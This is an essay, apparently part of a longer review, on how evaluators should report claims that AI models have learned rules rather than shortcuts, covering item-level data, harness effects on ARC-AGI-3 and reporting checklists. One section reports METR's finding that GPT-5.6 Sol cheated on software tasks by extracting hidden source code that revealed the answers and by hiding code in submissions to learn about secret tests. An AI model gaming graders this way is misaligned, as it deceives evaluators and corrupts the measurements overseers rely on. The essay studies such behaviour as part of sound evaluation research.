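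Correlations of this kind can't distinguish a rule from a shortcut that works on both tests. If the hypotheses in two entailment tests reused words from their premises, models that guess from word overlap would do well on both, and the tests would have high convergent validity. The correlations also describe a population of models, while a claim about a rule usually concerns one network or one way of training.

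Checking discriminant validity could still help to assess a diagnostic test. In Yan and colleagues' letter test, for example, models had to both translate letters and add. If their scores correlated more strongly with their skill at translating letters than with their skill at ordinary addition, the test would mostly be measuring translation.

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, are more concerned with what an average hides. One of their examples is a system that identified people's sex from photographs with 90% accuracy but was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They want researchers to break results down by features that might affect performance, build tests that vary those features systematically, and publish the result for every item along with information about the item. They cite an analysis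 that found only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results.

These guidelines are also about scores, but they are very useful for checking claims about rules. Anyone with the test items and the system's individual answers can think of a new rival rule years later and count how often the answers agree with it. Burnell and colleagues mention "Clever Hans" cases, such as an image classifier that recognised ships and horses partly by watermarks on the pictures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* goes further and argues that nobody can assess a test's validity without item-level data. It describes a public archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 items.

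The GenBench evaluation cards, which Hupkes and colleagues introduced in 2023, deal directly with generalisation. A researcher fills in a short form with the reason for the experiment, the kind of generalisation it tests, how the test data differ from the training data, where that difference comes from, and at which stage it occurs. For HANS, the card would show that the fine-tuning sentences came from people and the test sentences from templates. None of the five entries would name the rule that the templates are meant to expose.

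*Best Practice* (2026) is official guidance on automatically scored tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring in advance, record the model version and all settings, keep full logs, run several trials per item, and look for unintended shortcuts. It also recommends that they choose their prompts using different items from those used for the final score. The guidance excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover how to infer from a score that a system has learned a rule.

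A draft guide from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a section on analysing and reporting results, according to its January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), gives more detail on interpretation. It recommends stating a test's purpose, methods, settings and uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. For instance, if a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the evaluator should add that the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. Like the 3/n bound, that interval applies only to questions similar to those tested.

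### A list for claims about rules

The table combines these standards with what the earlier cases suggest. "Inferred" means that none of the standards above clearly requires the item.

| What to report | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its domain | A system can be right on one domain and wrong on a wider one | Published for abilities in general (Bean and colleagues, International Network); inferred for rules |
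| The rival rules considered | A result supports a rule only against particular alternatives | Inferred |
| The share of test items on which the rules disagree | If it is small, a system that follows the rival still scores well | Inferred |
| Results by item type | An average can hide complete failure on a rare type, such as sums with long carries | Published (Burnell and colleagues) |
| Results by seed | Runs with almost equal test scores can follow different rules, as on HANS | Partly published (Burnell and colleagues ask for separate runs in some cases); inferred for seeds |
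| Overlap with training data | The system may remember the items or their pattern | Published (Bean and colleagues, ISED) |
| The prompt, settings and tools | They can change a score without any change in the model | Published (International Network, ISED) |
| How unintended solutions count | The same runs can give very different scores | Inferred, though the International Network tells evaluators to look for them |

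The two items about rival rules matter most, and they often take little work. A researcher can write the rival as a short program, run it on the test set and count its wrong answers. If the rival makes no errors, the test can't rule it out, and the researcher should say so. Some rivals, such as "use whatever similar examples were in the training data", are too vague to program. For these, the researcher can at least describe a test the rival should fail.

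Suppose a researcher had seen only the scores of Zhang's BERT on problems from its own sampling method, which were 95.5% or higher at every depth. The researcher might have written, "BERT has learned logical deduction." A better version would be:

A BERT network trained on Rule-Priority problems and answering without written steps correctly solved at least 99.3% of SimpleLogic problems of depth 2 or less under both sampling methods, Rule-Priority and Label-Priority. At depth 6, it solved 95.5% of Rule-Priority problems and 57.3% of Label-Priority problems. One rival rule is to answer "true" when there are many conditionals. That answer is wrong for only 7.3% of Rule-Priority problems with 80 conditionals. When the number of conditionals did not help predict the answer, the network's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. The variation between seeds is unknown.

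This is much less exciting, but readers can see that the results support at most a claim about short proofs. They can also see what to try next, such as more seeds or a third way of sampling the problems.

### One model, two harnesses

The settings can make a very large difference to the newest models' results. A harness is the software that presents a test's tasks to a model, passes on the model's actions, and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the new model's results with two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules by playing. The score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people.

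In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games as percentages.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
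| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At maximum effort, changing only the harness changes the score by 36 points. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did at any effort setting with the Standard harness.

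OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already criticised the official harness in July for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the increase is good evidence that the low scores partly reflected lost memory, which is a limit on performance.

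ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike, and because a truly general intelligence should manage with its own notes. It now reports both results, which seems right because they support different claims. The 99.9% shows that Astra can work out how to play almost all these games efficiently with the memory features OpenAI built for it. It doesn't show how far Astra has improved on a model tested without them. Yet according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol got in the Standard harness. With the same harness for both models, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55.

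Neither score shows which rules Astra used. ARC Prize also looked at Astra's notes, where it used its own shorthand to record the positions of objects, how they interacted and what to do next. In the Standard harness, Astra can use these notes when choosing later moves, so they are probably better evidence of its rules than an explanation a model gives after its answer. A researcher could test this by changing one rule in the notes and checking whether the next moves follow the changed rule.

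### Three scores from the same runs

How evaluators treat unintended solutions can also matter a great deal, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure Sol's "50% time horizon" on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

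| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is far above the range where its tasks give reliable results, and leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks.

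Each treatment fits a different claim. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can satisfy the scoring program by any means. Counting it as failure measures how often the model solves the task as intended, which is closer to what most readers want to know. But this may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without the shortcut. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated is fair only if the remaining tasks are representative, which is doubtful if the model cheats more on tasks it finds hard. Closing the loopholes and running those tasks again would measure ability better.

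METR's horizon is a score and doesn't concern a particular rule, but a system can get the scoring program to accept its work without solving the task, just as it can produce the right grid in a puzzle with an unintended or incorrect rule. Counting such grids as failures would lower o3's score on text from 75.6% to about 55%. The human score would fall from 73% to between 54% and 68%, depending on how the unclear answers are counted. So o3 is slightly ahead of people when only the grid matters, but level or behind when the rule matters too.

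Evaluators can label these cases separately and let readers decide how to count them. When CAISI used language models to search its test records for cheating, it gave them an extra flag for unintended solutions. CAISI also distinguishes solution contamination, where a model finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. If evaluators reported the number of runs in each category, readers could recalculate the score for the claim that interests them.

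METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't regard the evaluation as formal oversight. ISED wants evaluators to disclose this kind of conflict of interest.

### The cost of reporting more

Some items in the list are expensive. One ARC-AGI-3 run with Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness cost $26,098, so ten repetitions would cost about $261,000. Training a large model from several seeds would cost far more. The International Network says it is still an open question what evaluators with little money should do first.

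But the cost argument applies to only part of the list. Stating the domain and the rival rules takes only some thought, and researchers already have the answers to individual items once they have run a test. If they can train with only one seed, they can limit the claim to that network. Burnell and colleagues suggest weighing the cost of a detailed analysis against the harm that a failure could do. By that standard, a claim about a medical system deserves more checks than one about a puzzle.

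Breaking down the results also has a statistical cost. If a researcher compares 20 independent item types and uses the usual 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons. Naming the rival rules before the test also helps, because each rival predicts which items the system should get wrong.

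### Following the form only

People can also complete a checklist without meeting its purpose. In the review by Bean and colleagues, most articles defined the ability, but many of the definitions were open to dispute. Even specialists disagreed about how to classify the articles, and when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. A ticked box is therefore only rough evidence that a paper has met a requirement.

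A researcher could satisfy the "rival rules" item by naming a rival that no network would learn. Bean and colleagues ask for explanations alongside checklist answers, which helps a little. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. Publishing the answers to individual items is probably the best protection, because critics can then test the rivals that the researcher chose to ignore.

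### When developers train on the diagnostic test

Publishing everything creates a different problem, because developers can train on a published test. They may do so by accident, since language models learn from huge amounts of internet text. ISED adds that developers can use a released test to generate more examples of the same kind. Bean and colleagues point out that a test can lose its value even if it never enters the training data, because developers keep the methods that happen to raise their scores on it.

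Diagnostic tests may be especially vulnerable to training on similar examples, because their items often follow a few patterns. For example, when McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, BERT seems to have learned to give passive sentences whatever label those examples gave them.

New items from the same templates wouldn't expose a rule like that, so researchers need to keep whole kinds of item out of training, as McCoy and colleagues went on to do. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) develops this into a general method, which trains models on part of a set of behavioural tests and then checks the models on kinds of behaviour absent from that part.

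Another solution is to keep the test secret. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a programme that tests volunteers' models on data the volunteers can't see (NIST, 2026). ISED thinks that withholding a small part of a test isn't enough and that evaluators may have to withhold a large part. Withholding items conflicts with Burnell and colleagues' demand for public results on every item. As a reasonable compromise, evaluators could publish the item types, the results for each type and a few examples, and let independent researchers inspect the rest. They could release the full test once they had replaced it.

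Keeping test items secret matters less for a rule with an exact definition, such as addition, because anyone can generate new sums, including kinds that the developers didn't expect. Training on difficult sums is a legitimate way to teach a network to add, but a high score on the kinds of sum it practised is weak evidence that it can handle other kinds.
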